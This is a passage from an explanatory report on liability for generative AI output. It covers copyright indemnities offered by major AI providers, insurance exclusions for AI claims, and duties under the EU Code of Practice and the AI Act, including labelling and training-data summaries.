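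The Munich judgment shows why the explanation matters. According to LG München I, Google argued that neither the publishers' online complaint nor their lawyer's letter revealed an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies, and that the publishers had not explained why the remaining claims were untrue. The court did not accept this argument, but a court applying the older search-engine rule might have. Google also said that a machine-learning revision had removed the text, so the false statement may have stopped appearing without anyone at Google deciding it was false.

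Evidence about how quickly platforms respond comes mostly from disputes, which overrepresent complaints that went badly. Response times ranged from an hour, for Russmedia to delete the Romanian advertisement, to 16 months, for OpenAI to fully answer an access request. Deleting one page is much simpler than searching a model's training data, but that hardly explains the whole difference.

### Indemnities, terms and insurance

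Since 2023 the largest providers have offered some business customers conditional indemnities, which are promises to defend them against copyright claims and pay any resulting damages.

| Company | Whom it protects | Main conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Paying business customers of Copilot and of its hosted OpenAI models | Customers must leave the filters on and not try to infringe; developers who build on the hosted models must also add required safeguards |
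| Google | Business customers of listed cloud and office services | No protection for deliberate infringement, or if the customer disables filters or ignores source citations |
| OpenAI | Business customers and developers who use its models | No protection if the customer knew or should have known that the output infringed, changed it, or turned off safety features |
| Adobe | Business customers with eligible plans for its image generator, Firefly | Only certain features; no protection for material that the customer adds |

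Adobe can offer its indemnity at less risk because it trained Firefly mainly on its own stock library, openly licensed works and works whose copyright has expired. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training images had come from other AI generators, including Midjourney. A licence from the person who uploaded such an image may not settle claims by artists whose work the other generator was trained on.

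Microsoft, Google and OpenAI generally exclude trade mark claims over a customer's commercial use of an output from their indemnities. This exclusion matters more because image models refused logos least often of the categories Hoag and colleagues tested. A business that advertises with a generated picture containing a recognisable logo may have no protection from either the filter or the indemnity.

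These indemnities cover intellectual property but not defamation, and consumers usually get no indemnity. OpenAI's consumer terms make users responsible for how they use its output and limit the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount a user paid in the previous year. Midjourney warns in its terms that it will seek to recover its losses from users who knowingly infringe. Such terms bind only the people who accept them, so they cannot prevent Disney or Arve Hjalmar Holmen from suing the companies.

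Businesses used to rely on insurance for much of the remaining risk. A standard American liability policy covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and copyright infringement in advertisements. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard industry policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Specialist insurers sell separate AI cover, though some of it pays only when a system performs below an agreed standard.

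Suppose a bakery sends a chatbot-written newsletter that falsely says a rival sells contaminated bread. The rival can sue the bakery for publishing the statement. The AI company's indemnity would not apply, and the bakery's insurer might refuse to pay if its policy has one of the new exclusions. The bakery's best protection is to have somebody check the newsletter before it goes out.

### The EU code and the AI Act

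The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its copyright chapter asks them to do five things:

- adopt and follow a copyright policy
- crawl only material they can lawfully access, without bypassing paywalls or using known piracy sites
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
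- take proportionate steps to prevent infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms
- name a contact for copyright owners and deal with their complaints

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find their own way of showing that they do.

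| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; from 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Mark generated content in a form that software can detect | Providers of generators | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems; since 2 December 2026 for older ones |
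| Tell people that a realistic fake is artificial | Anyone who uses AI to make one, except for private purposes | Since 2 August 2026 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce model developers' duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcing the labelling rules is mainly the job of national authorities. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work, so the labelling duty interferes with parody much less than a filter does. But the exception for private use may cover the person who faked the picture of the teacher, if he did it out of personal spite and had no professional purpose.

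To deal with reposting, California requires large AI generators to embed hidden marks in pictures, video and sound. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users any origin information a file contains and may not knowingly remove it. If the platforms comply, content credentials should survive much better than in The Washington Post's test.

The AI Act does not give copyright owners a right to damages, but they can use a developer's published training summary as evidence in a copyright suit. The summary need not list every work. Under the Commission's template, large developers name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, so an illustrator whose small website supplied a few hundred pictures will probably not find the site listed.
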